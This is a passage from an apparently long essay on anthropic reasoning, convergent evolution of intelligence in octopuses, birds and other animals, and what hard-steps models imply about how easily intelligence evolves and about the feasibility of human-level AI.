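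Betting seems to favour thirders too. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, Neal (2006) supposes that at each awakening Beauty can take a bet that wins 2 dollars on tails and loses 3 dollars on heads. If she gives heads a probability of one half, she should expect to lose money on each bet. But if she always accepts, she wins 4 dollars in total on tails and loses 3 on heads, so she profits on average.

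These bets can't show whose probability is right. A halfer who realizes that she will make the same choice at every awakening can also count both wins and accept the bet. Armstrong points out that people who disagree about the probability can still always act alike, depending on how they treat such linked choices.

SIA also offers a reply to the doomsday argument, the argument from SSA that humanity will end fairly soon. About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose that either 200 billion people will ever live, or our descendants will spread to the stars and the total will be a billion billion. A person picked at random has a one-in-two chance of being among the first 100 billion in the first case, but only a one-in-10-million chance in the second. Under SSA, our early position therefore multiplies the odds of the shorter future by 5 million. SIA multiplies the odds of the longer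 future by 5 million, because it contains 5 million times as many people, so the two factors cancel, as they did in the coin toss.

Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie accept the doomsday argument. Neal thinks it is absurd, and compares it to a case where someone learns that their Himalayan village of 100 people is the highest in the world. If they don't know whether the world has a few million people or a few billion, the same reasoning would lead them to favour the smaller figure by a factor of a thousand, because being among the highest 100 people would then be less unusual. Anyone who uses SSA to set our existence aside as evidence has to accept such conclusions or find a reference class that avoids them.

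Neal also tests the rules by imagining companions who know everything we know. Suppose a dozen intelligent plasma beings live in every star, and those in the Sun start talking to us. They want to know whether intelligence evolves around one star in 10 or one in 1,000. To them, the Sun is an ordinary star, and they were 100 times as likely to find people near it if the first theory is true. They therefore conclude that intelligence probably evolves easily. Under SIA, we would agree. Under SSA, with planet-dwellers as our reference class, we would stay at even odds despite having the same evidence.

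We could restore agreement under SSA by including both kinds of being in the reference class. But if planet-dwellers far outnumber star-beings, the star-beings must start out favouring rare planetary life 100 to 1, just because it would make beings like themselves less unusual. If star-beings far outnumber planet-dwellers, SSA gives the same result as SIA. So what we should believe about evolution on planets would depend on how many beings live in stars, which seems irrelevant.

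This is a better argument for SIA than the bets are, although it isn't conclusive. A defender of SSA can answer that the star-beings could have looked at Earth and found nobody, whereas we couldn't have. But the defender must then accept that two well-informed friends can share all their evidence and still rightly disagree about how common life is.

### Objections to SIA

If someone gives any probability above zero to a universe with infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises that probability to 1. Shulman and Bostrom note that many people will object to reaching such a strong conclusion about the world almost without looking at it. A reader in an online discussion of their paper replied that the mistake lies in careless use of infinity, not in SIA.

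SIA also causes problems when the numbers are finite. In the Presumptuous Philosopher thought experiment, physicists have two equally plausible theories, one implying that the universe contains ten trillion intelligent species and the other that it contains ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes that the first theory is a trillion times as likely. If an experiment then contradicts that theory, he decides that the experimenters made a mistake or committed fraud, since the chance of either is far higher than one in a trillion.

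Snyder-Beattie and colleagues decline to adopt SIA for this kind of reason. They accept that SIA could greatly undermine their result, but say it would equally undermine any other scientific finding that implied fewer observers. They also imagine a theory that every planet has an enormous number of copies on "other planes", which nobody would take seriously but which would be hard to refute under SIA.

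Defenders have several replies. The physicist Ken Olum suggested assigning lower priors to theories that predict larger universes, which would cancel SIA's preference for size. Neal finds this contrived, but he thinks it raises a fair question about where priors for whole universes come from. We have no experience from which to judge whether a vast universe is more or less plausible than a small one, so our sense that the philosopher is wrong may not be reliable.

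Neal also separates theories that disagree about the size of the universe from those that disagree about how densely observers fill it. Imaginary companions support SIA's preference for higher density, but not its preference for larger universes, about which they would be just as puzzled as we are. How easily intelligence evolves is a question about density, so the most troubling versions of the Presumptuous Philosopher, which concern size, don't directly apply. But Neal admits to some unease when the factor is a trillion instead of 10 or 100, and here it could be 10<sup>999</sup>.

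SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. There are about 10<sup>21</sup> times as many bacteria as people on Earth, so if bacteria were intelligent observers, a randomly chosen observer would almost certainly be a bacterium. Under SSA, the fact that you are human would therefore lower the odds that bacteria are intelligent by a factor of about 10<sup>21</sup>, even if no one had ever studied bacteria. Under SIA, it would not change those odds, because intelligent bacteria wouldn't add to the number of observers with your experiences.

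None of this settles which rule is right, but someone who is undecided can't just use SSA as the cautious option. If they give SIA only a one-in-four chance of being right and average the two rules' results using those odds, the 23 percent from the single-step example rises to 42 percent.

### The Great Filter and the simulation hypothesis

Accepting SIA has consequences beyond evolution. The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless matter from developing into civilizations that spread visibly through space. Since we see no such civilizations, something must make them rare. The obstacle could come before our stage of development, such as a hard evolutionary step, or after it.

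Shulman and Bostrom explain why SIA favours a late obstacle. Civilizations like ours, which see no sign of others, would be more numerous if intelligence is common but almost never spreads than if it is rare. Suppose you give a late obstacle only a 0.1 percent chance, and an early one would make civilizations like ours a billion times rarer than a late one would. Under SIA, the odds go from about 1,000 to 1 against a late obstacle to about a million to 1 in favour.

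A late obstacle could mean that civilizations usually destroy themselves, that travel between stars is practically impossible, or that older civilizations prevent newcomers from doing anything easily visible. The philosopher Katja Grace argued in 2010 that a late obstacle should also lower our confidence in very powerful AI. An advanced AI should be better than its makers at crossing space, so if such systems were common, we would expect to see signs of them.

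Shulman and Bostrom think another consequence of SIA may make Grace's point irrelevant. If computer simulations of brains can be conscious, advanced civilizations could create far more people with our experiences than evolution does. Under SIA, a small initial suspicion that we live in a simulation could then become near certainty. Advanced AI would make such simulations easier to build, so SIA would also directly favour the possibility of AI.

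The simulation hypothesis weakens SIA's support for very easy evolution. Once civilizations are common enough to claim most of the resources suitable for computing, more civilizations add few simulated observers. SIA would then count little against intelligence evolving some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system. The argument from the date at which we evolved also becomes less secure, because the history that simulated people see need not match that of the planet where their simulators evolved. But if Hard Intelligence were true, almost all the universe's resources would still go unused, so its probability under SIA remains negligible.

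### Avoiding the choice

Neal rejects both rules. He thinks you should use all your evidence, including every memory, but ignore the fact that the memories are yours. The evidence is then only that someone with exactly these memories exists. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning ("indexical" information is information about which observer you are).

Full non-indexical conditioning usually gives the same results as the self-indication assumption (SIA) without needing a reference class. Each planet with intelligent life has a tiny chance of producing a person with exactly your memories. If there are 10<sup>999</sup> times as many such planets, the chance that this person exists somewhere is 10<sup>999</sup> times as high, as long as that overall chance is still small.

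Neal then adds a limit that the simple version of SIA leaves out. Your memories don't include meeting aliens, and if intelligence were too common, another species might have colonized Earth or contacted us. Let *p* be the chance that someone with your memories arises if nobody interferes. Let *f* measure how readily species spread or make themselves known, and *V* how much opportunity they have had to do so near us. The expected number of interfering species is *fpV*, so the chance that someone like you exists is about

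*p* × e<sup>−*fpV*</sup>

The probability that we would exist and see an empty sky is greatest when the expected number of interfering species is one. Up to that point, our existence is evidence that intelligence evolves more easily, but the empty sky is evidence against it evolving much more easily than that.

Our existence may only slightly change the estimated chance of a single transition. Neal considers a transition whose chance is probably between 4 and 25 percent, with an average of 11.1 percent. If species never interfere with each other, our existence raises the average to 13.7 percent. With *V* set to 10 in his model, the average stays at 11.1 percent, because many other factors could also explain why we exist. For a factor in *f*, such as the chance that a civilization avoids destroying itself, the average falls from 11.1 to 8.9 percent. This makes our future look worse, but much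 less so than the doomsday argument does.

These shifts are modest partly because Neal starts with a fairly narrow range for each factor. If the range for a transition's chance extended down to one in 10<sup>20</sup>, the formula would still sharply reduce the probability of such low values. His method therefore does little to distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 20 percent chance, but it counts heavily against the extreme rarity that a wide log-uniform prior allows.

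Armstrong thinks looking for the right probability is a mistake. If the Sleeping Beauty experiment is repeated many times, heads is the right guess in half of the experiments but at only a third of the awakenings, and probability theory doesn't determine which to count. He asks instead what Beauty should do, given the coin's ordinary probability, the fact that her copies will all choose alike, and how much she cares about them.

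Suppose the coin creates one person on heads and two identical people on tails, and each can buy a ticket that pays a dollar on tails. If they care about everyone's total winnings, tails counts twice, and they should pay up to 67 cents. If they care about average winnings, they should pay no more than 50 cents. People who care about the total therefore bet like thirders, and people who care about the average bet like halfers, though they agree on all the facts. Selfish people are harder to classify because, as Armstrong finds, two definitions of selfishness lead to different decisions.

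The same reasoning applies to bets on evolution. If every civilization at our stage bet that intelligence evolves easily, enormous numbers would win if it does and only a few would lose if it doesn't. Someone who cares about the total winnings across all civilizations should therefore bet as if SIA were true, while someone who cares about the average should bet as if SSA were. This could guide a decision, but a forecaster can't use it to get the probability that intelligence evolves easily, because on Armstrong's view our existence doesn't determine one.

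### If the universe is large enough for everyone

SSA treats our existence as uninformative only if the universe is large enough to contain observers whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. An infinite universe would be large enough, as would one that extends far enough beyond what we can see. If the universe were no bigger than the part we can see, even people who reject SIA could count our existence as evidence against Hard Intelligence.

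SIA has a different problem in an infinite universe. Easy and hard evolution both produce infinitely many observers like us there, so comparing totals no longer works. Shulman and Bostrom note that either rule then needs another way to measure groups of observers. A natural choice is to count observers within equal volumes of space, which restores SIA's factor of 10<sup>999</sup>.

Under Neal's method, the factor disappears once the universe is so large that someone with your exact memories almost certainly exists under both hypotheses, because that person's existence is then not evidence for either. He estimates that a brain could hold any of about 10<sup>30,000,000,000</sup> different sets of memories. Even if every star had an inhabited planet, the universe would have to be nearly that many times larger than the visible part before you could expect a duplicate. Under Hard Intelligence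 it would need to be about 10<sup>1000</sup> times larger again, which only adds a thousand to an exponent of 30 billion.

An infinite universe would exceed any such limit, and it would also undermine ordinary evidence. Faulty instruments would produce every possible wrong measurement somewhere, so we would learn nothing from the fact that somebody had obtained a particular result. Neal suggests ignoring infinity for now, since he doubts that questions about our own neighbourhood can depend on whether the universe is infinite or just unimaginably vast. On his own method, however, this question depends on it a great deal, because our existence is overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence if the universe is vast but finite, and no evidence if it is infinite.

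## What octopuses, birds and other clever animals show

Even someone who rejects SIA can use clever animals outside our ancestry as evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because we could have existed without them. Shulman and Bostrom accept them as evidence that it evolves fairly easily, but they also describe several ways this evidence could be misleading.

### Why a second case matters

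Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait. The selection effect guarantees that any trait our evolution required arose at least once, but not that it arose again in another lineage, so a second origin is evidence that the trait evolves fairly easily.

Suppose an innovation happens at a constant rate, as in the hard-steps model, and has an expected waiting time of β. The chance that it happens again outside our ancestry within a time τ is

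1 − e<sup>−τ/β</sup>

The octopus and human lineages split over half a billion years ago, so τ in the table is 0.5 billion years.

| Expected time (billion years) | Chance of a repeat within 0.5 billion years |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63% |
| 5 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 10<sup>10</sup> | 1 in 20 billion |

A repeat is over 1,000 times as likely with an expected time of 0.5 billion years as with one of 1,000 billion. Dates from our own ancestry can't distinguish between expected times this well. In the earlier single-step example, expected times of 100 billion and 10<sup>10</sup> billion years fitted Earth's date almost equally well, but one repeat favours the shorter time by a factor of 100 million.

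Even someone with a very pessimistic prior should change their mind after seeing an innovation evolve a second time. Suppose their prior for the innovation's expected time is log-uniform from 100 million years to 10<sup>10</sup> billion years. With a habitable window of 5.5 billion years, this prior gives an 84 percent chance that the innovation was a hard step. One repeat within half a billion years lowers that chance to about 4 percent.

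The calculation assumes that the two cases are independent. If both lineages inherited a trait that made the innovation easy, the fact that it evolved twice shows only that it was easy once that trait existed. The calculation also assumes that the other animal has the ability, which is harder to judge in an octopus than in an ape.

### The octopus

The last common ancestor of octopuses and humans lived at least 560 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe it as a tiny wormlike creature, also ancestral to earthworms and roundworms, with an extremely primitive nervous system. It may not have had a brain, according to *Children of time*, a paper about when animal intelligence appeared.

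Octopuses have about 500 million neurons. That is about 500 times as many as a honeybee and roughly 10,000 times as many as most other molluscs, the group that includes snails and clams. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness* (2025) notes that, relative to body weight, the nervous systems of octopuses and their close relatives are larger than those of fish and reptiles but smaller than those of birds and mammals.

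Most of these neurons are in the octopus's arms. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022) puts the share at three-fifths, with only 45 to 50 million neurons in the central brain and most of the rest in two large lobes behind the eyes. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* (2022) gives a slightly higher figure for the arms, about 350 million. Only about 30,000 nerve fibres connect the brain, the eye lobes and the arms, whereas about 200 million connect the two halves of a human brain. The octopus's brain chooses an action, and neurons in the arms control most of the details. An octopus often hunts by pushing its arms into crevices it can't see into, and *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* (2025) notes that the arms can coordinate some of this sensing and movement without the brain.

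The central brain is also unusual. In people, neighbouring patches of the brain's surface control neighbouring parts of the body, forming a map. *Cerebrotypes in Cephalopods* (2021) reports that researchers have found hardly any such maps in octopuses and their relatives, although *Cephalopod Behavior* (2022) mentions a recent study that found one in a squid. Other features resemble ours. Octopuses have a barrier between blood and brain, which other molluscs lack, and their brains produce combined electrical signals similar to those of vertebrates.

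In the best-known experiment on octopus learning, published in 1992, Graziano Fiorito and Pietro Scotto trained some octopuses to attack either a red ball or a white one, and let untrained octopuses watch from a neighbouring tank. The watchers then mostly attacked the same colour, and learned to do so in fewer trials than the trained animals had needed. They may have been imitating the trained octopuses, or seeing another octopus attack a red ball may simply have drawn their attention to red balls.

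Evidence that octopuses use tools comes from the wild. In 2009 Julian Finn and colleagues described veined octopuses in Indonesia that dug up discarded coconut shells, carried them under their bodies for up to 20 metres, and later hid inside them. Carrying a shell makes walking slow and awkward and gives no protection, so the octopus benefits only when it later hides inside.

In 2021, Alexandra Schnell and colleagues tested whether cuttlefish, which are close relatives of octopuses, could wait for a better reward. Each of the six animals could see food in two chambers. One opened at once and held a piece of prawn, while the other opened after a delay and held a live shrimp, which cuttlefish prefer. If a cuttlefish took the prawn, it lost the shrimp. All six learned to wait, and their maximum waiting times ranged from 50 to 130 seconds. When the shrimp's chamber never opened, they took the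 prawn, so they weren't just slow to act. The animals that waited longest also did best on a separate learning test, though six animals is a small sample for a correlation.

These experiments show flexible behaviour, but we can't tell from them how octopus intelligence compares with a crow's or a monkey's. The *NSF Workshop Report* (2025) points out that tests designed for land vertebrates are hard to adapt to octopuses, and that even a well-equipped laboratory may suppress behaviour that octopuses show in the sea. An octopus could therefore be more or less capable than its results suggest.

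Genetic studies support the idea that octopus brains became complex separately from ours. In 2015 Caroline Albertin, Oleg Simakov and colleagues published the first octopus genome. They found 168 genes for protocadherins, proteins that help neurons form the right connections. That is more than twice as many as mammals have, and far more than in the other invertebrates they examined. Vertebrates gained their extra protocadherins independently.

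In 2022 Grygoriy Zolotarov and colleagues found a similar pattern in microRNAs, short molecules that control how much protein a cell makes from its genes. Octopuses and their close relatives have gained dozens of new microRNA families, which are active mainly in the nervous system. The only comparable increase the researchers knew of had happened in vertebrates. In both cases, two lineages separately expanded molecular machinery they had inherited from their common ancestor, so these results don't show that the machinery was easy to evolve in the first place.

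### Crows, parrots and elephants

Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago and already had a vertebrate brain, so crows are a less independent case than octopuses. But crow behaviour is easier to compare with that of apes.

Shulman and Bostrom mention Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow who bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. She did this without training and succeeded in nine of ten valid trials. In 2016 Christian Rutz and colleagues found that wild-caught crows of the same species bend plant stems when making tools. Betty may therefore have been applying a habit of her species to a new material, which would be less impressive than inventing the hook on the spot.

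Wild New Caledonian crows cut tools from twigs and leaves, and *Children of time* notes that the tools' designs vary between regions in ways that suggest gradual improvement. Goffin's cockatoos, a species of parrot, make separate tools for wedging, piercing and scooping, and use them one after another. New Zealand's kea, another parrot, can use sticks to set off baited traps.

Bird brains are small but densely packed with neurons. Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons of 28 bird species in 2016 and found that large parrots and members of the crow family have at least as many neurons in the forebrain as monkeys with much larger brains. A raven has about 1.2 billion neurons in the part of its brain that corresponds to our cerebral cortex.

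That part lacks the six layers of the mammalian cortex, and biologists have long debated whether birds and mammals inherited the same circuits or evolved them separately. Two studies in Science addressed this in February 2025. Eneritz Rueda-Alaña and colleagues tracked the development of sensory circuits in chicken, gecko and mouse embryos. They found that neurons with similar roles form in different places and at different times in birds and mammals, which suggests that the circuits evolved separately. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues compared the cells. They found that the neurons that dampen activity are very similar in chickens and mammals, but many of those that pass signals on have changed a great deal since the common ancestor. Birds and mammals therefore seem to have evolved similar circuits separately, partly from kinds of neuron they both inherited.

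Elephants are closer relatives of ours, and our last common ancestor lived about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks elephants with the great apes for their tool use, sense of number, empathy and ability to recognize themselves in mirrors. Their brains hold about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as ours, but about 98 percent are in the cerebellum, which helps control movement. Their cerebral cortex has only 5.6 billion, about a third as many as ours.

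*Children of time* counts at least eight lineages that have independently combined intelligence, social life and tool use. The table gives approximate dates for six of them, in millions of years before the present. The last column is based mostly on brain size relative to body size, which is only a rough guide to intelligence.

| Lineage | Last common ancestor with humans | When its present level of intelligence probably evolved |
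|---|---|---|
| Octopuses and relatives | At least 560 | Mostly the last 100 |
| Parrots | 300 | 40–30 |
| Crows and relatives | 300 | The last 15 |
| Elephants | 100 | The last 30 |
| Dolphins | About 90 | The last 20 |
| New World monkeys | At least 36 | The last 27 |

The octopus date is recent because complex brains seem to have evolved after the ancestors of octopuses had lost their shells and needed other ways to avoid being eaten by fish. Octopuses' distant relative *Nautilus*, which still has a shell, has a simple ring-shaped brain that probably resembles those of the earliest cephalopods.

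### What these animals share

The shared ancestor of all these animals may already have had a trait that was very unlikely to evolve. Eyes, for example, have evolved about 40 times, but all of them detect light with proteins called opsins, and many use the same controlling gene, PAX6. The common ancestor of animals with eyes already had both. The 40 origins are good evidence that eyes are easy to evolve once an animal has opsins, but they don't show that opsins themselves are easy to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some obscure mechanism in the ancestor of octopuses and humans could likewise have made intelligence easier to evolve.

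Nervous systems are the most obvious candidate for an unlikely step in evolution. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that nervous systems had evolved only once, so the first neurons might have required extraordinary luck. Research on comb jellies, transparent sea animals that swim with rows of beating hairs, has since cast doubt on whether nervous systems evolved only once.

In 2014 Leonid Moroz and colleagues reported that comb jellies lack many of the genes other animals use to build neurons, and apparently don't use common chemical messengers such as serotonin and dopamine. They proposed that comb jellies evolved neurons independently. In 2023 Pawel Burkhardt and colleagues reported that many neurons in a young comb jelly are fused into one continuous net. In other animals, neurons are usually separate cells that pass signals across small gaps.

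Whether neurons evolved twice depends partly on which animals branched off first. In 2023, Darrin Schultz and colleagues used the arrangement of genes on chromosomes to argue that comb jellies split from all other animals before sponges did. Comb jellies have neurons but sponges don't, so on this family tree either neurons evolved twice or the ancestors of sponges had them and lost them. Other analyses put sponges first, which makes a single origin easier to defend, and biologists haven't settled the question.

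If neurons did evolve twice, evolving them was probably not a hard step. But comb jellies never evolved brains, so they aren't evidence that it's easy to evolve a nervous system that can give rise to a brain. The lineages in the table all inherited their neurons from the same ancestor as we did.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that our evolution may have depended on luck at this point, in avoiding an evolutionary dead end like those that Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall modelled. Nervous systems may evolve quickly on most planets with life, but the kind that takes over first may rarely be able to develop into large brains. On the few lucky planets, several lineages could become clever at the usual pace, so neither convergent evolution nor the dates of our own evolution would show that Earth had been lucky.

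The octopus makes the idea somewhat less plausible. Its brain is organized so differently from ours that the lucky feature would have to be something more basic than a particular brain layout, either in the neurons themselves or in the genes that control their growth.

All the clever animals also live on the same planet. If Earth's geology or its place in the Solar System is unusually good for intelligence, every lineage here benefits. The fact that cleverness evolved more than once on Earth is therefore evidence of how easily it evolves on planets that share any such advantages, but not of how common those planets are.

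Another possible shared cause is the asteroid that wiped out the large dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Relative brain sizes seem to have changed little for most of the time that dinosaurs dominated the land, and to have risen sharply afterwards. If dinosaurs had kept every other land animal from becoming clever, crows and elephants would owe their intelligence to the same accident as we do, and would count as one piece of evidence instead of several.

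The timing fits the asteroid explanation only loosely. Mammals grew larger soon after the extinction, but their brains began to grow faster than their bodies only about 10 million years later. Parrots, crows, elephants and dolphins took tens of millions of years to reach their present level of intelligence. The asteroid may have created the opportunity, but several lineages then evolved intelligence separately. Octopuses fit even less well, because their ancestors had probably begun to evolve complex brains before the impact.

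A mass extinction also needn't be a rare event. Earth has had five major ones in the last 540 million years. If intelligence needed one to remove the dominant animals, the expected wait would be short compared with how long Earth stays habitable. The wait would be longer if the extinction had to be just severe enough to remove those animals without also killing the ancestors of the intelligent ones.

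*Children of time* finds no single environmental change that could explain all the cases. Another possible shared trigger it considers is the cooling of the climate over the last few tens of millions of years, which might have helped warm-blooded animals keep large brains from overheating. But parrots probably became clever before the main cooling, and parrots, early monkeys and elephants all became clever in warm regions.

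### From clever animals to people

None of these animals does science or builds cities. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a crow's or an octopus's brain may work in a way that evolution can't easily extend to human-level intelligence. They compare such a brain to a chess program, which can beat any person at chess but can do little else. Crows and octopuses are much more versatile than chess programs, but we don't know whether their versatility depends on the same mechanisms as ours.

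Other animals may lack language entirely. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues discuss the theory that human language depends on an operation called merge, which combines two items into a unit that can itself be combined with others, so that sentences can grow without limit. If merge needed several mutations that were useless on their own, its evolution could have been extremely improbable. Other researchers think that language evolved gradually under natural selection, as eyes did. Comparing the animals in the table can't show which view is right, because none of them has anything clearly equivalent to language.

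The biologist Ernst Mayr pointed out that only one of the perhaps 50 billion species that have lived on Earth developed high intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that intelligence can be likely overall even if each route to it is unlikely, as long as there are enough routes. We also can't infer from Mayr's figure how common intelligence is on other planets, because the odds for each species would be just as low if every planet with life had 50 billion species and produced one civilization.

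Lineweaver also doubts that human-like intelligence would evolve elsewhere. He has used the octopus as evidence, since its lineage split from ours nearly 600 million years ago and has not produced a technological species. He thinks clever animals are similar because they inherited similar nervous systems.

*Children of time* answers that this argument confuses the age of the lineage with the age of its intelligence. The ancestors of octopuses had simple brains for most of those 600 million years, and the lineage has included animals as clever as today's octopuses for perhaps 100 million years at most. Most of the other clever lineages are younger still, so they have had little time to evolve greater intelligence.

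Suppose that animals at roughly the level of crows and monkeys have existed outside our lineage for 30 million years, and that the step from their level to ours has an expected time of 500 million years. The formula for repeats then gives a 94 percent chance that none of them has taken the step. If the step is practically impossible, the chance is 100 percent. The lack of a second human-level species therefore barely helps distinguish a moderately slow step from an extremely hard one. It does count against an expected time of 10 million years, which would leave only a 5 percent chance of finding no other such species.

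Even that conclusion may be too strong, because the first species to reach human-level intelligence could prevent others from following. Mills and colleagues suggest that human-like intelligence may have evolved more than once among our close relatives, and that our ancestors then drove the others to extinction by taking over their niche. Researchers still debate whether this happened to the Neanderthals, who had brains as large as ours and made composite tools and ornaments.

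If a species that reaches human-level intelligence usually prevents others from reaching it, whichever species asks why it is alone will be the only one at that level. An earlier species might have stopped our ancestors in this way, and its members would now be wondering why they were unique. Shulman and Bostrom note that the argument works best if most intelligent species can make technology. Most clever animals on Earth could in principle handle tools, although whales and dolphins may be exceptions.

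Neanderthals would be poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily even if they were as intelligent as us. They and we descend from an ancestor that lived less than a million years ago and already had a large brain and stone tools, so both species inherited the results of whatever luck was needed to get that far.

Mills and colleagues also question whether any single ability makes humans special. Tool use, problem solving, following another animal's gaze and passing on learned behaviour all occur in other species. They cite a comparative study that found no higher mental ability in humans without some precursor in other animals. Even if each ability exists in some other animal, combining them could still be a hard step, as could extending one of them far enough to have new effects.

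They add that an industrial civilization tens or hundreds of millions of years ago might have left no recognizable trace, so we can't be sure we were the first. *Children of time* finds it very unlikely that such a civilization existed, because the species that built it should have had clever relatives, and fossil skulls show none at the right time. The troodontids, small dinosaurs with the largest brains for their size of any dinosaurs outside the bird lineage, were only about as well equipped as a modern ostrich or chicken.

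The same paper argues that almost every planet with animals will eventually produce a technological species. All human technology depends on cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves the inventions of the last. No other animal has cumulative culture to nearly the same degree. But it rests on simpler abilities, such as general intelligence, social life, tool use and social learning, which evolved together in at least eight lineages.

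The paper explains why they appeared so late with a model in which each lineage's intelligence rises and falls at random. Intelligence can't fall below zero but has no upper limit, so the cleverest animals tend to become cleverer over time. If the number of species also grows exponentially, more and more lineages reach high levels. On this account, intelligence took half a billion years of animal evolution because evolution had to explore a huge range of possibilities, though no single change was very improbable. The model also implies that other technological species would probably evolve on Earth after us.

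This explains the animals in the table fairly well, although palaeontologists disagree about whether the number of species really grows exponentially or levels off. It is less convincing for the step to human intelligence, because the model assumes that human intelligence lies further along the same scale as a crow's. If cumulative culture instead requires a rare combination of changes, eight clever lineages provide perhaps only eight times as many chances as one, which makes little difference if the odds are one in a billion.

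The paper's argument from dates has a similar weakness. Humans appeared about 580 million years into the roughly 1.8 billion years for which Earth should be able to support animals, and the paper treats this early arrival as a sign that the step from animals to people wasn't very hard. But even if getting from animals to people took a single hard step, that step would fall in the first third of the available time on about a third of the planets where intelligent life evolved.

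Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, list three explanations that remain once we account for the clever animals. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily from the first nervous systems. There may be a hard step between the intelligence of crows, octopuses or chimpanzees and our own. Or the common ancestor of all these animals may have had an unusually extensible nervous system, which we must have inherited given that we exist.

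Crows and octopuses evolved their abilities separately, so it is very unlikely that there was a hard step between their common ancestor's simple nervous system and those abilities. That stretch covers most of the history of brains, and ruling out a hard step there should make anyone more confident that intelligence evolves easily. But it also makes a hard step in each of the remaining places more likely than before. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the evolution of intelligence involved no hard step, and a 20 percent chance each of a single hard step in the first nervous systems, between those and crows, or between crows and people. If the evidence from animals rules out the middle possibility, the chance of no hard step rises to 50 percent, and the chance of one between crows and people rises to 25 percent.

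## Whether a hard step could lie between apes and humans

For AI engineers, it matters more when evolution's hard steps occurred than how many there were. They could ignore five hard steps if all of them came before the first brain, but a single hard step between apes and humans could leave them stuck trying to reproduce a change that never happens on most planets.

Shulman gives two reasons to worry less about early steps. Engineers already have computers, so they don't have to invent multicellular bodies, and they can dissect and study the nervous systems that evolution has already produced. But if every hard step came early, the distance from a mouse's mind to ours may be short, and human-level AI might follow mouse-level AI with little warning.

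It isn't obvious which evolutionary steps came too early to matter for AI. Shulman and Bostrom cite Shane Legg, who argued that the relevant developments began with nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, and Eric Baum, who thinks some came earlier, because the way genomes are organized helps evolution search for good designs. A step between apes and humans would be relevant on either view.

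### What the dates allow

Our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom infer with high confidence that at most one hard step has happened since. Some readers of their paper think even one is unlikely. In an online discussion of how much computation AI might need, one participant argued that a hard step between apes and humans would imply about 100 hard steps in all, far more than Earth's history allows.

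The hard-steps model can settle most of this disagreement. If *n* hard steps fit within a window of length *T*, the chance that a particular gap between them is no longer than *x* is

1 − (1 − *x*/*T*)<sup>n</sup>

With five steps in 5.5 billion years, a gap lasts 6 million years or less about 0.5 percent of the time, and 500 million years or less about 38 percent of the time. Which figure applies depends on when the last step first became possible. The table uses Shulman's dates for great apes, primates and mammals, taking the early end of his range for great apes and the middle for primates.

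| The step became possible with | Million years ago | Chance of a wait this short: 2 hard steps | 5 hard steps | 10 hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The split from chimpanzees | 6 | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| Great apes | 18 | 0.7% | 1.6% | 3.2% |
| Primates | 70 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 12% |
| Mammals | 280 | 10% | 23% | 41% |
| Early complex brains | 500 | 17% | 38% | 61% |

A rougher calculation gives similar results without assuming a number of steps. A very hard step that became possible 6 million years ago was about equally likely to happen at any time from then until the window closes, perhaps 1.1 billion years from now. Only 0.5 percent of that period has passed. If the step became possible 500 million years ago instead, 31 percent of the period has passed.

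Shulman and Bostrom's limit of one hard step since the split from chimpanzees is well supported. Two hard steps since then would have to be no more than 6 million years apart, which has a chance of about 0.5 percent if there were five hard steps in all. For three, the chance is about one in 80,000. So the human brain is very unlikely to be the product of a long series of near-impossible accidents since the split.

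The recent date of a single hard step between apes and humans is surprising only if the step had to wait for apes. If the last hard step made observers possible, they will always find that it happened fairly recently, because nobody existed earlier to date it. If it had to wait for apes, a step that typically takes 10 million years fits the dates about 60 times better than a nearly impossible one. If it had been possible since early complex brains, a step that typically takes 500 million years fits only 1.2 times better than a nearly impossible one.

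A hard step between apes and humans is unlikely, by the factor of 60 above, but it wouldn't imply that there were 100 hard steps. The argument about 100 steps is wrong because the short gap need not be typical. With 100 hard steps, about 10 percent of gaps would last 6 million years or less, so a gap that short would no longer be very strange. But the chance of having a fifth of the window left would be about one in five billion. One unusually short gap among five is a far better explanation than 100 steps.

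Hanson drew a stronger conclusion in his blog post *Hope For A Lumpy Filter*. Using an estimate that Earth will support life for another 1.75 to 3.25 billion years, he inferred that only one or two hard steps have happened on Earth, and none in the last half billion years. But if a very hard step became possible 500 million years ago and happens at some point while Earth supports life, his estimate implies a 13 to 22 percent chance that it has already happened. That is only a mild reason to doubt that there was a recent hard step. Most estimates of the time left are shorter, which makes the chance higher.

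The hardest thing to judge is when the step first became possible. A brain change that leads to human intelligence in an ape might not help a fish. If the change helps only a large-brained social animal with hands, it has probably been possible for tens of millions of years, and the relevant chances are those for great apes and primates, between about 1 and 12 percent. The timing would then be moderate evidence against a hard step.

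Suppose someone gives a 25 percent chance to a hard step between the intelligence of crows and that of humans, split equally between a step that could happen only after apes evolved and one that became possible with early complex brains. The dates nearly rule out the first possibility and leave the second about as plausible as before, so the total falls to about 14 percent.

### When the assumptions fail

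These calculations assume a constant rate from the moment a step becomes possible. If clever species become more numerous over time, the rate should rise, which makes a hard step less plausible because most of the opportunities for it would still lie ahead of us. If the rate grows steadily from zero, a step that has been possible for 500 million years would have only about a 10 percent chance of having happened by now, instead of 31 percent.

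The opportunity for the step could also be temporary. Suppose the step could happen only in one kind of ape, which typically survives for 10 million years and rarely evolves again. On planets where the step happens at all, it would happen within 6 million years about 45 percent of the time, however improbable it is. The short gap after the split from chimpanzees would therefore not be evidence against a hard step.

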